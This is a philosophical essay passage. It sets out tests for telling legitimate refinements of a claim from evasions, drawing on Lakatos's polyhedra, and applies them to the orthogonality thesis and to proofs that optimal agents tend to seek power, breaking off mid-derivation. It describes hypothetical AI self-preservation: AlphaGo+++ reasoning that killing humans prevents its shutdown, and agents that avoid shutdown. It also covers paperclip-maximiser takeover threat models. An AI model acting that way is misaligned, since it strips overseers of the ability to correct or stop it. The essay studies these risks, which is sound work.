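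## How can a legitimate refinement be told from an evasion?

The philosopher Antony Flew gave the best-known everyday example of an evasion in *Thinking About Thinking* (1975). Hamish McDonald reads about a brutal sex attacker in Brighton and says no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a man from Aberdeen who has done worse. Instead of admitting he was wrong, Hamish says no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing.

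Most people can see that Hamish is cheating, but it is harder to say how, because anyone who learns from a counterexample also narrows their claim. Suppose he had argued that Scots grow up going to church, that churchgoing children learn to be ashamed of violence, and that adults rarely do what they have learned to be ashamed of. Suppose also that the man from Aberdeen never went to church. Hamish could then admit he was wrong about Scots in general and restrict his claim to Scots who grew up in the church. The new claim may well be false too, but it is not an evasion.

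Five tests help to tell the two replies apart.

1. *Origin:* Does the new condition come from the step of the argument that the counterexample breaks?
2. *Openness:* Does the defender announce the change? If the defender says that nothing has changed, do earlier texts contain the narrower meaning?
3. *Content:* Does the claim still say something, or has it become true by definition?
4. *Application:* Is there independent reason to think that the cases people care about meet the condition?
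5. *Carry-through:* Does every later conclusion carry the condition too?

### Where the condition comes from, and who announces it

The test of origin comes from Lakatos, for whom it distinguishes lemma-incorporation from other ways of restricting a claim. An argument doesn't support its conclusion in cases where one of its steps fails. If Hamish excludes those cases, the rest of his argument still gives him some reason to believe the narrower claim. He could instead have excluded the man from Aberdeen by restricting the claim to Scots from outside Aberdeen. But the argument would still fail for a man from Glasgow who never went to church, and Hamish would have no warning of it.

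The step in question must also fail for the counterexample. If the man from Aberdeen had gone to church every Sunday, Hamish would have to look for the failure in a later step, and he might reasonably ask whether the man had ever learned to be ashamed of violence. But if the crime is the only evidence that he hadn't, then "ashamed of violence" has begun to mean "would not commit such a crime", and the claim is losing its content.

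The test of openness comes partly from Lakatos. The teacher in his dialogue refuses to repair a lemma with the words "I meant", and Alpha complains that Delta's concept of a polyhedron "seems to have as many 'hidden' clauses as there are counterexamples". A silent change is dishonest, and it also does harm, because people who relied on the old claim don't know to check what they built on it. Even a sound definition can fail this test. In 1865 August Möbius introduced the clauses that exclude the joined tetrahedra, and Lakatos complains that some modern textbooks reproduce his definition without mentioning the solids that prompted it, which leaves students with no idea what the clauses are for.

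Sometimes a defender replies that the word had the narrower meaning all along, so there is no change to announce. The defender should support this claim with evidence from before the counterexample appeared.

### What is left of the claim

The test of content also comes from Lakatos. "No true Scotsman would do such a thing" cannot be false if anyone who does it is by definition not a true Scotsman. Alpha's joke definition of a polyhedron has the same defect, and at least one mathematician seriously proposed something close to it. In 1832 Johann Hessel called polyhedra that satisfy Euler's formula "Eulerian". In 1860 Richard Baltzer suggested giving a special name to the others instead, since he considered them not genuine. Hessel's label is harmless because one still has to find out which polyhedra are Eulerian, whereas Baltzer's proposal makes all genuine polyhedra Eulerian by definition.

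A claim can also lose content without becoming empty. Lakatos devotes two sections of the book version of *Proofs and Refutations* to what he calls the problem of content. Each added condition reduces the number of things a theorem covers, even if the condition has a good origin. One remedy he discusses is to look for a deeper proof, which needs fewer conditions.

Nineteenth-century mathematicians also tried to extend the formula to the awkward solids by adding terms to it, as the sociologist David Bloor recounts in *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus* (1978). Roughly put, the expanded formula sets the total at 2 for each separate surface, minus 2 for each tunnel, plus 1 for each cut needed to turn ring-shaped faces into ordinary ones. It gives the correct totals for the hollow cube, which has two surfaces (2 + 2 = 4), the picture frame, which has one tunnel (2 − 2 = 0), and the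 crested cube, which has one ring-shaped face (2 + 1 = 3).

Ludwig Matthiessen's hidden edges also made awkward solids fit, but he could choose as many as he needed. The number of tunnels in a picture frame is fixed, so the longer formula can still be wrong. For the two tetrahedra joined along an edge, which form one connected surface with no tunnels or ring-shaped faces, the formula gives 2, but the true total is 3. A claim can therefore keep its content when terms are added, provided that people can determine the value of each term without looking at the answer.

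### Using the narrower claim

Lakatos gives no test for whether a refined claim applies to actual cases, and pure mathematics hardly needs one. The theorem about simple polyhedra is true whether or not anyone ever encounters a simple polyhedron. Claims about advanced AI do need such a test, because people use them to decide what to expect from machines and what to do about it.

Hessel knew of cubes of lead sulphide inside translucent crystals of calcium fluoride. A collector who used Euler's formula to check a count of corners and edges would go wrong with a specimen like that, although the theorem would still be true. She would first need to look at the crystal to find out whether it had another one inside. She couldn't rule one out on the grounds that the formula would otherwise fail. Similarly, if Hamish takes in a lodger from Aberdeen, he can't take reassurance from his improved claim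 until he knows something about the lodger's upbringing.

Carry-through has a root in Lakatos. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a blog post, quotes his list of the stages of the method, and one stage is to check the consequences that people had already accepted from the conjecture that has now fallen. Lakatos also notes that one consequence of Euler's formula is that there are only five regular solids. The derivation is short. Suppose that every face has *p* sides and that *q* faces meet at every vertex. Each edge belongs to two faces and joins two vertices, so *pF* = 2*E* and *qV* = 2*E*. Substituting these into *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 and dividing by 2*E* gives

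1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1/2 + 1/*E*.

The left side must therefore be more than 1/2. Since *p* and *q* are both at least 3, only five pairs satisfy this, and they correspond to the tetrahedron, cube, octahedron, dodecahedron and icosahedron.

The urchin is a spiky solid with twelve star-shaped faces. All its faces are alike, each has five edges, and five meet at every vertex, so it has as good a claim to be regular as the cube. But 1/5 + 1/5 is less than 1/2. The derivation does not apply to the urchin, because its vertices minus edges plus faces total −6, not 2. Anyone who restricts Euler's formula to simple polyhedra must therefore also restrict the claim that there are only five regular solids. Someone who accepts the restriction on the formula but still makes that claim without qualification is keeping a conclusion after giving up the reason for it.

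In an argument about the world, the later conclusions include forecasts and decisions. Hamish may carefully limit his claim to churchgoing Scotsmen whenever someone mentions the man from Aberdeen, and still leave his door unlocked whenever he is in Scotland. His reply to the counterexample would be legitimate, but his behaviour would still depend on his original claim about all Scotsmen.

### When the critic has stretched the word

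The tests so far assume that the counterexample is genuine, which Delta disputed. He complained that his opponents had expanded the concept of a polyhedron, and Lakatos takes the complaint seriously in a part of the book headed "A reappraisal of monster-barring". When the class first guessed the formula, they had in mind solids such as cubes, prisms and pyramids, and the formula was true of those. The hollow cube and the picture frame became counterexamples only when the critics persuaded the class to call them polyhedra.

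Such stretching comes in degrees. A contributor to *LAKATOS discussion*, a thread on a philosophy forum, starts from the definition of a sandwich as food with a filling between two pieces of bread. A burger seems to meet this definition, although people don't clearly regard burgers as sandwiches. The contributor then offers an unpeeled banana between two pieces of bread that stand some distance apart. Accepting this as a sandwich requires stretching "filling", "food" and "between" all at once, and a person who refuses is hardly being dogmatic.

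Historically, the word "polyhedron" was used in different senses. Bloor notes that Cauchy used it for roughly what people would now call convex polyhedra, but Adrien-Marie Legendre's 1794 textbook applied it to any solid with plane faces, which includes the hollow cube and the picture frame. So a defender of Cauchy could fairly say that his theorem was never about picture frames, but that reply would not work for someone defending the general statement as a reader of Legendre would have understood it.

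Barring a case is therefore legitimate if the narrower meaning was on record before the case appeared, and if the defender has kept to it and not relied on the wider meaning when nobody was objecting. The record could be a definition, the author's examples, or a step in the argument that makes no sense under the wider meaning. Delta's general complaint passes this test, but his particular definitions do not. For example, the clause about planes that cut a polyhedron in a single polygon has no record from before Ernest de Jonquières needed it to exclude the picture frame.

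Critics should also admit when they are stretching a word, and it helps if they have a reason besides wanting to refute a theorem. Louis Poinsot had such a reason in 1809, when he argued for counting star-shaped figures as polygons. The equation that gives the edge of a regular heptagon in a circle also gives the edges of two star-shaped heptagons, so anyone who solves it finds all three. A critic without such a reason could be accused of what Henri Poincaré complained of in 1908, when he said that people had invented strange new functions only to find fault with their fathers' reasoning. But the critic's motive doesn't settle whether a counterexample is legitimate, and not all odd counterexamples were invented to refute a theorem. The hollow cube, for example, came from a mineral collection.

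Successfully barring a case saves only the original claim. If someone stretches "bachelor" to include married men who live like bachelors, "all bachelors are unmarried" is still true in the old sense. Bloor considers this objection to Lakatos and replies that mathematicians routinely redraw the boundaries of their concepts as part of their reasoning. What holds for the wider class of cases may matter more than whether the original claim survives. Someone about to build a solid with a tunnel has good reason to ask what the total is for that solid, and they still won't know after establishing that Cauchy never meant to include picture frames.

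### Do the tests depend on Lakatos's picture of mathematics?

The logician Solomon Feferman objected that proofs and refutations account for only part of how mathematics develops. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, reports a related criticism from Mary Leng that counterexamples may have driven older mathematics but did not drive the mathematics of the twentieth century. Both objections may be right without affecting the tests, which concern only what people should do once a counterexample turns up. Still, a field can make progress without famous counterexamples, and not every good definition began as a repair.

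Werndl's own criticism bears more directly on the test of origin. Lakatos thought highly of "proof-generated" definitions, which Werndl explains as definitions that mathematicians need in order to prove some valuable conjecture. One example comes from the plausible-sounding but false conjecture that a limit of functions with unbroken graphs must also have an unbroken graph. The functions *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on, for *x* from 0 to 1, have unbroken graphs, but their limit is 0 everywhere below 1 and jumps to 1 at the end. The proof works if the whole graph approaches the limit at a common rate, and mathematicians have a definition of this condition, called uniform convergence, because the proof needs it.

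Werndl studied definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, the mathematics of how changing systems behave in the long run, and found three other kinds of justification. Some definitions capture an informal idea that is useful for describing the natural world. Others match a condition that mathematicians already valued, or remove a redundant clause from an earlier definition. She argues that these justifications can be reasonable. If so, a condition may be legitimate even if it did not come from a step in the proof. Delta's definition of a polyhedron as a surface is an example, since Lakatos remarks that it suits topologists, who are interested in polyhedra mainly as a way to learn about surfaces.

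But Werndl agrees with Lakatos that monster-barring and exception-barring are inferior ways to handle counterexamples. Someone who restricts a conjecture without looking at its proof does not know whether the restricted conjecture is true. A topologist's interest in surfaces justifies having a word for them, but it doesn't show whether all surfaces made of polygons satisfy V − E + F = 2. So when a condition fails the test of origin, it is worth asking whether it has another justification and, if it does, whether that justification supports the claim or only the choice of vocabulary.

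Bloor raises a deeper challenge. He argues that nothing is a counterexample until people treat it as one, much as nobody is a knight until someone knights them. On his account, mathematicians negotiate over which cases count, and mathematics "is whatever is the outcome, and nothing more". He uses a theory from the anthropologist Mary Douglas to predict how different groups will respond to anomalies. He expects small groups that feel threatened and worry about loyalty to bar monsters. He expects large, stable institutions with many ranks to prefer exceptions and reinterpretations, which leave a place for everybody, and competitive, individualistic societies to welcome anomalies and produce something like Lakatos's own method.

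*Mathematical Monsters* (2019) describes the resulting dispute between Bloor and the philosopher John Worrall, one of the editors of Lakatos's book, as a classic debate. Bloor saw that Lakatos's pupils respond in all these ways while sitting in the same classroom, which on a simple reading refutes his theory's prediction. He suggested that people may try out arguments from social settings other than their own. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

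Even if Bloor is right about the causes, the tests still measure something. People can negotiate over whether to call the crested cube a polyhedron, but the first cut across its ring-shaped face doesn't produce a new face, whatever they decide. Delta may defend his definitions out of loyalty to the theorem, and a critic may attack the theorem to make a name for herself, but one can still check which step fails and whether the new condition repairs it. Bloor's theory does give a reason to check more carefully when the people judging a reply have a stake in the claim.

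### Counterexamples that are mistaken

Under Lakatos's rules, mathematicians should discard a conjecture when they meet a global counterexample. In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft chapter of *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), the philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023) accepts this rule for mathematics once someone has proved that the case is a counterexample. He thinks it is bad advice almost everywhere else, because people sometimes misjudge cases. If a community permanently abandons any theory after one contrary report, it will eventually reject a true one.

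His worry about adding conditions comes from curve-fitting. For any number *n* of measurements (at different values of *x*), there is a polynomial with *n* adjustable coefficients whose graph passes through all of them. If one measurement is wrong, the curve passes through it too, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. The curve usually misses new measurements, and the scientist then needs a longer polynomial that may look quite different. Statisticians call this overfitting. They prefer a simpler curve that misses some of the points, partly because a bad measurement will then stand out.

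Williamson sees the same pattern in philosophers' attempts to define knowledge. One traditional definition is justified true belief. But someone who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a justified true belief about the time, and most people would deny that she knows it. Edmund Gettier published cases like this in 1963. Philosophers responded by adding clauses, others found counterexamples to the longer definitions, and the definitions kept growing without converging. *Biting Bullets*, an essay on Williamson's book, makes the underlying point that a theory that could accommodate any judgement does not explain the judgements people actually make.

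So a defender may sometimes be right to leave the claim as it is and reject the counterexample. This could become an excuse to reject any inconvenient case, but Williamson sets demanding conditions. In *Heuristics* (2023), another chapter of the book, he argues that many judgements about cases come from rules of thumb that usually work and sometimes misfire. For instance, people assume that small changes don't matter. If Mary is in London and takes a step, they conclude that she is still in London, which is nearly always true. A defender who blames a rule like this for an apparent counterexample has to identify the rule, give independent evidence that people use it, and show how it produces the judgement in question. When the dispute is over a word such as "know", the defender must also explain why the word refers to what the theory says it does, despite how people use it. Williamson knows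 of no promising attempt to do all this for justified true belief, which he thinks was a poor definition from the start.

Lemma-incorporation can look like the overfitting that Williamson describes, since it too adds a clause after a counterexample. But the condition "simple", which the teacher introduced for the picture frame, also dealt with several solids that nobody had in mind at the time. A clause that exists only to remove one case seldom works so well on others. Williamson grants that extra complexity is sometimes worth having. His example is Saul Kripke's very successful work on the logic of possibility and necessity, which made the truth of a sentence depend on a further parameter, a possible world.

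### Arguments without a proof

Mathematicians can eventually prove the improved theorem about polyhedra, whereas repairing an informal argument only removes the fault that the last counterexample exposed. The repaired argument may be better, but it could have any number of other faults, and no agreed procedure will find them all.

This affects the test of origin most. Cauchy's proof has three steps that anyone can list, but an informal argument usually leaves several steps unstated, and two careful readers may divide it up differently. Someone defending the instrumental convergence thesis against an agent that looks like a counterexample can always add a step that the agent fails, and then claim that the argument had depended on it. This would be Delta's method, with hidden lemmas in place of hidden definitions. It also gives the defender the kind of freedom that worries Williamson.

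A step that the author wrote down before the counterexample appeared is better evidence of a legitimate refinement than one that a defender finds afterwards. If nobody wrote it down, the defender can still show what goes wrong in the reasoning without it, and should present the step as a discovery. A condition is also more credible if it deals with several unrelated cases, as "simple" did. None of this is decisive, so a verdict on a condition's origin will often be a matter of degree.

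The remaining tests rely less on a proof. We can check openness and carry-through by comparing what people wrote at different times and for different purposes. We can check content by asking what would make the claim false, though this takes more care when the claim is about most cases or about what is possible. Application depends on evidence about the world, and it matters more in arguments about AI than in geometry. A collector can open a crystal to see whether it contains another, but nobody can yet examine a superintelligence to see whether it meets an argument's conditions.

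## How have exceptions to the orthogonality thesis been handled?

Bostrom hedged the orthogonality thesis from the start, using the phrases "in principle" and "more or less" and a technical sense of "intelligence". A hedge can be an honest limit on a claim or a way to avoid awkward cases, and readers can usually tell which from the surrounding text.

### Bostrom's wording

The words "in principle" mark the thesis as a claim about possible agents and are not an exception clause. Bostrom writes in a note that he means logical possibility.

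"More or less" is an exception clause that could excuse anything if left unexplained, but Bostrom explains what he has in mind just before he states the thesis. He mentions that simple systems can lack the memory for complicated motives, that connecting motives to decisions takes processing power, and that a self-modifying mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for long. He calls these constraints weak, and none of them concerns morality. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticise the argument for catastrophe but read the clause in the same way, assuming that it covers paradoxical goals, not ethical limits. So if someone discovered that superintelligent minds are never cruel, a defender could not cite "more or less" as evidence that the thesis had allowed for this.

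Before stating the thesis, Bostrom also defined "intelligence" as skill at means-ends reasoning, because he thinks this ability matters most for predicting what a system will do. He illustrates the definition with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be superb at planning and therefore highly intelligent by this definition.

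Readers noticed early on that Bostrom's thesis uses a narrower sense of intelligence than the everyday one. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, restates the thesis as a claim about intelligence "so understood", meaning skill at means-end reasoning. Bostrom did not introduce this narrower sense to escape a counterexample.

### Minds that are too simple, and minds that want to be stupid

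Armstrong (2013) defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but he also gives the most careful list of exceptions and concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". One exception relies on Kurt Gödel's discovery that for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true statement, its Gödel statement, that the system can't prove. In this example, an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. Becoming that being would not help, because that being couldn't prove its own Gödel statement. Other exceptions are goals that refer to intelligence more simply, such as an agent's wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who would like it to be less efficient.

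Armstrong therefore defends the amended thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, provided the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence.

The condition about complexity is a good example of lemma-incorporation. Bostrom argues that an intelligent search for plans can serve any goal. His argument fails for some goals because the search has to refer to the goal, and Armstrong describes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to check each time. The reason for the failure is the same whatever these goals are about.

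It is not clear that Armstrong still needs the condition about self-reference after his first change to the thesis. A mind that wants to be stupid can search for plans perfectly well, but it won't stay intelligent once it carries them out. This matters for Bostrom's statement that agents can "freely vary" in intelligence and goals, if he means that they can change over time. But Armstrong drops that idea and claims only that the agents can exist. He admits that an agent with this goal could arguably start at any level of intelligence, though he finds it hard to see how it could have become intelligent.

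The condition is also broader than it needs to be. A mind whose only goal is to become as intelligent as possible has a goal that refers to its own intelligence, so Armstrong excludes it, although that goal is compatible with high intelligence. Beta made a similar mistake when he wanted every face of a polyhedron to be a triangle, which would have excluded the cube. But one can apply the broad condition just by reading the goal. If Armstrong had excluded only goals that are incompatible with high intelligence, the thesis would have become true by definition.

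These exceptions barely weaken the thesis, since hardly anyone is worried about an AI whose goal is to be unintelligent. Armstrong also tries to strengthen the thesis. Bostrom claims only that the agents it describes are possible, while Armstrong argues that they could exist in our universe and that, if people can build advanced AI at all, they could give it an extremely broad range of goals. For AI that people could build, he defends a slightly weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. A minor problem is that he keeps "more or less" in the amended thesis even after listing the exceptions, and does not explain what else the phrase is meant to cover.

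### Would a brilliant mind see moral truth?

A more serious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and act accordingly. On this view, such a mind could not turn people into paperclips if doing so were wrong, and a very large class of combinations of intelligence and goals would be impossible. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because it requires so much. Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them, and philosophers dispute all three claims.

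Bostrom notes that David Hume's theory of motivation would block the objection, since Hume thought beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. But Bostrom does not rely on this theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. It may also be possible to build a mind so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. These are substantive claims, any of which could be wrong.

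Bostrom also replies by appealing to his definition of "intelligence". Even if every fully rational agent would grasp the moral facts and be moved by them, an agent might be superb at means-ends reasoning and lack whatever other faculty it takes to grasp them. This reply is rather like those of Delta, who always had a narrower meaning of "polyhedron" ready, but Bostrom had already given his definition and his reason for it, and his reply leaves the thesis open to refutation. A critic could argue that nobody can plan well in a world full of people without understanding them, or really understand them without coming to care about them. If that were true, it would refute the thesis in Bostrom's own sense of "intelligence".

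Armstrong gives the best reason to doubt that high intelligence would make an AI moral. He describes an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, such as what would happen if someone adopted a certain policy. The oracle is connected to a much less intelligent machine that wants paperclips. The machine asks the oracle what each of its options would lead to and picks the one that yields the most paperclips. The combined system plans brilliantly but never considers morality. Anyone who rejects orthogonality therefore has to hold that nobody could build such an oracle, or that it would stop working when connected to such a machine.

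A critic might instead deny that the combined system is really intelligent. Heylighen (2026) reports in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that Bill Hibbard and others make a similar complaint, saying that an AI that tried to maximise happiness by filling the universe with smiley faces would hardly be showing intelligence. As an objection to orthogonality, this would be monster-barring by the critic. Refusing to call the system intelligent would not change its ability to outplan everyone, which is what people are worried about.

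The thesis itself supplies a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent mind must be good, because a single paperclip-maker that is possible in principle is enough to refute that claim. Armstrong wanted to use the thesis in this way. He wrote, when introducing an online version of *General purpose intelligence*, that the paper would succeed if it forced people who assume that a smart AI would find the right morality to argue for that view.

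### Does the risk argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but object to how people use it. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the second premise is about instrumental intelligence but the first is about general intelligence, since Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

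Müller and Cannon argue that using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not help. A generally intelligent AI could reflect on its goals, as people do, and might revise them. An AI that is only instrumentally intelligent would not be dangerous enough. A chess program, for example, deals only with the board, and to become a threat it would have to notice things outside the game, such as its need for electricity. Müller and Cannon think that this ability to move between narrower and wider frames belongs to general intelligence. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Believers in the risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

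Both senses of the word come from Bostrom. He defined it narrowly in one place, and it is reasonable to check whether it keeps that meaning elsewhere, so a charge of stretching the concept would be unfair.

Häggström replies that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. A program that steps outside the game to secure its electricity in order to win is still reasoning from means to ends. He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent program such as AlphaGo+++ could consider any thought that a person can, but whether it would accept that killing everyone has "negative utility" depends on what the phrase means. The claim is false if the phrase means fewer victories at Go. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the program may well see that the claim is true and not care.

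This is a good answer, and it isn't monster-barring, because Bostrom published his definition nine years before Müller and Cannon's paper and Häggström shows that the risk argument can keep to it throughout. Müller and Cannon's evidence from human beings is also weaker than it looks. Their example is an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it. That adult already cared about the child's enjoyment, and reflection only helped the adult decide which aim came first. Refuting Häggström would require showing that reflection gives a new goal even to a mind that has only one, which would take something close to the Moral Realism Tall Order.

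Häggström then goes further than he needs to by suggesting that we treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample. His reason is that he can hardly think of a mental ability that would not serve some goal. But almost any ability could serve some goal, so it is hard to imagine what a counterexample would be.

Even if Müller and Cannon were right, AI might not be safe. They themselves say that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

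### The paperclip-maker that changes its mind

Häggström's weakest reply is to another critic, the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a superintelligent paperclip-maker couldn't rise above its narrow outlook, realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that this would contradict the assumption of the thought experiment, because the AI's goal would all along have been to maximise paperclips only until it found something worthier.

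This is monster-barring, because it rules out by definition a paperclip-maker that abandons its goal on reflection. Any AI that did so would turn out not to have been a paperclip-maker. Häggström partly concedes the point later in the same paper. He writes that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it" because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible, which would be in doubt if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true.

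He could avoid the circularity by identifying an agent's goal without relying on what the agent does after reflecting. Armstrong suggests a rough test in a footnote, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If an AI had produced paperclips in every situation it was put in, and then stopped making them after a week of moral philosophy, it would have had the goal and lost it by Armstrong's test. This would be Lindenfors's counterexample to the claim that such goals are stable.

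A tendency for superintelligences to become benevolent might not be a counterexample to orthogonality. Read strictly, Bostrom's thesis and Armstrong's amended version require only that an agent can combine great intelligence with a strange goal, not that the combination lasts. If every superintelligence were bound to become benevolent within hours, a defender could still correctly say that a superintelligent paperclip-maker had existed before then. But that claim would be of little use to anyone worried about the long-term future, because the argument for catastrophe requires the goal to last long enough to do harm.

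### From possible goals to probable ones

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, accepts that an AI could in principle pursue a bizarre goal very effectively. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published in 2020, he objects to a picture that often accompanies the thesis. AI systems steadily become more intelligent in this picture while a separate project tries to work out which goals to give them, and the result is disaster if that project finishes too late. Garfinkel thinks that making a system capable and giving it goals are usually the same process. A machine that learns from rewards starts out behaving almost at random, and it appears to have a goal only as it gets better at achieving it.

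Garfinkel's main example is a house-cleaning robot. A developer who rewards it only for removing dust will get a robot that throws away dusty valuables and rips open cushions to reach the dust inside. Nobody would sell that robot, and to make one that people would want in their homes, the developer first has to find a better way to convey what they care about. Progress in conveying goals therefore limits how quickly developers can build useful systems, which makes them less likely to be surprised by a highly capable machine with an absurd goal. Garfinkel sees no reason why this should change as a robot takes on more tasks.

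Garfinkel also explains how it could go wrong. The bad effects of a city-planning system's plans may be hard to see. Developers might get the system's goals close enough to right that it seems to work, but not close enough to be safe. He calls this an "unhappy valley". Someone who wants to cause destruction might also carry on with a system that any sane developer would abandon.

None of this contradicts the orthogonality thesis, because Garfinkel is talking about how systems come to have their goals. Richard Ngo, in *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, proposes that people should say whether their claims about AI safety apply during a system's training or after its deployment. A similar distinction is useful for orthogonality, because intelligence and goals might be separable in the finished agents that could exist and still develop together in training.

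Armstrong saw that his argument was most vulnerable to the objection that the process by which people build a superintelligence may never reach large parts of the space of possible goals. He separates two ways this might happen. *Convergence* is the claim that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals. *Incompleteness* is the claim that none of them could have goals from certain large categories. He argues against convergence that designers who saw their AI's goals drifting towards the same few would do everything they could to prevent it. He admits that this reply works less well against incompleteness, which, if true, would be enough to refute his claim about the AI that people could build.

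Heylighen argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models. On his account, values first arose because living things must maintain themselves. Natural selection gave them internal signals of what helps or harms them, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. He holds that language models have no such needs, but learn both their knowledge and human values from human writing.

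This may be a good description of how language models get their values, and it supports Garfinkel's view that ability and goals develop together. But it describes only one way of building an AI, so it isn't an objection to a claim about all possible agents. It also offers limited reassurance, because human writing includes plenty of cruelty and fraud, and a model that has learned to tell help from harm has the knowledge it would need to do either. Heylighen thinks the real challenge is making sure language models apply the ethical values they have learned.

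Another of his arguments does challenge the possibility claim. If an AI's values were separate from its intelligence, he says, it would have no way to focus on what is relevant. It would face so many possible outcomes that no physical computer could calculate a realistic utility function. This is a fair objection to AIXI, an idealised agent that Armstrong uses to show that any measurable goal can go with high intelligence, because AIXI is impossible to compute, but it is less convincing against real-world agents. Paperclips are easy to count, and although it is hard to predict which actions will produce the most of them, predicting what will make people happy is at least as hard. An agent could manage either task with rules of thumb, and it could learn from human writing what tends to matter in a situation without sharing the writers' aims.

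Competition between AI systems might also favour some goals over others. In online debates in 2026, some critics argued that a mind becomes very intelligent only if it keeps choosing to think, so a superintelligence devoted to a trivial goal is unlikely. But a paperclip-maker would also choose to keep thinking as long as better plans meant more paperclips. A more promising version is that, in a mind with many parts, the part that scores outcomes might stay crude while others grow more intelligent and take control of its behaviour, and the original goal might then be lost. This would be a reason to doubt that developers can fix an AI's goal in advance, but not to expect the new goal to be good for people.

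### What the argument for catastrophe needs

People have used the word "orthogonality" for claims of very different strength.

| Claim | What would refute it | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly intelligent agents could exist with almost any goal | A large class of goals that no such agent could have | Intelligence does not guarantee good goals |
| People could build such agents with almost any goal | A large class of goals that every attempt would miss | Careless or malicious people could build a dangerous one |
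| Training is likely to produce dangerous goals | Training that reliably avoids them | A reason to expect danger |

Bostrom's thesis is the claim in the top row. Armstrong argues for both that claim and the one in the middle row, though he does not say that he has proved the latter. He expects developers to aim for a narrow range of goals, so he sees the thesis mainly as a warning that they will have to work to instill the values they want.

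The argument for catastrophe needs something like the bottom row, because no claim about which minds are possible can establish Carlsmith's third premise, that alignment will be difficult. Häggström comes close to overlooking this when he says that a risk is just a nonzero probability of something going wrong, so the argument survives as long as there is some chance that the Moral Realism Tall Order is false. That would also be true if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion, though he says in a footnote that he does not mean a tiny probability. His own estimate is about 10 per cent over the next hundred years, for reasons he gives in a separate book.

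Orthogonality is a proper answer to the claim that a superintelligent AI would be too wise to hurt anyone, but not to Garfinkel's claim that developers will probably notice a dangerous goal during training. A defender who cites orthogonality in reply to him has moved from the top row of the table to the bottom without giving a reason. The unhappy valley would be a more relevant reply, and how much we worry about it should depend on how often a bad goal can be mistaken for a good one until a system is in use.

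## What did the attempts to prove instrumental convergence show?

Omohundro and Bostrom defended instrumental convergence informally, and other researchers have since tried to prove versions of it. Proving a theorem requires stating its assumptions, which makes it easier to find the one that fails in an apparent counterexample, although the theorem cannot settle what future AI systems will do.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues gave the proof that most later ones build on. They presented the finished version at a machine-learning conference in 2021.

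### Counting goals

In their model the world has a finite number of states, and each action moves the agent from one state to the next. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives whenever it is in that state. The agent multiplies a future reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step until the reward arrives. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, while one with γ near 0 gives little weight to anything beyond its next step. The theorem is about optimal policies, which are ways of acting that earn the highest possible total of discounted rewards.

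Take an agent that can either shut down permanently or enter a passage that leads to three rooms, where it must choose one room and stay forever. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the reward of each state independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. Let *s* be the reward for being shut down, *p* the reward for being in the passage and *M* the reward in the best of the three rooms. Shutting down earns *s* + γ*s* + γ²*s* and so on, which adds up to *s*/(1 − γ). Going on earns *p* + γ*M*/(1 − γ). If we multiply both totals by 1 − γ, we find that going on is better when

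(1 − γ)*p* + γ*M* > *s*.

With γ near 1, the passage hardly matters, and the agent shuts down only if shutdown has the highest reward of the four permanent states. This happens with probability 1/4, so the agent goes on with probability 3/4. With γ near 0, only *p* and *s* matter, and the probability of going on is 1/2. In between, it is 1/2 + γ/4.

Turner and colleagues do not need to assume evenly drawn rewards. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its numbers among the states. If shutdown has the highest reward of the four permanent states, a patient agent shuts down. Swapping shutdown's reward with a room's makes the agent prefer that room. There are three rooms, so for every arrangement that favours shutdown, three favour continuing.

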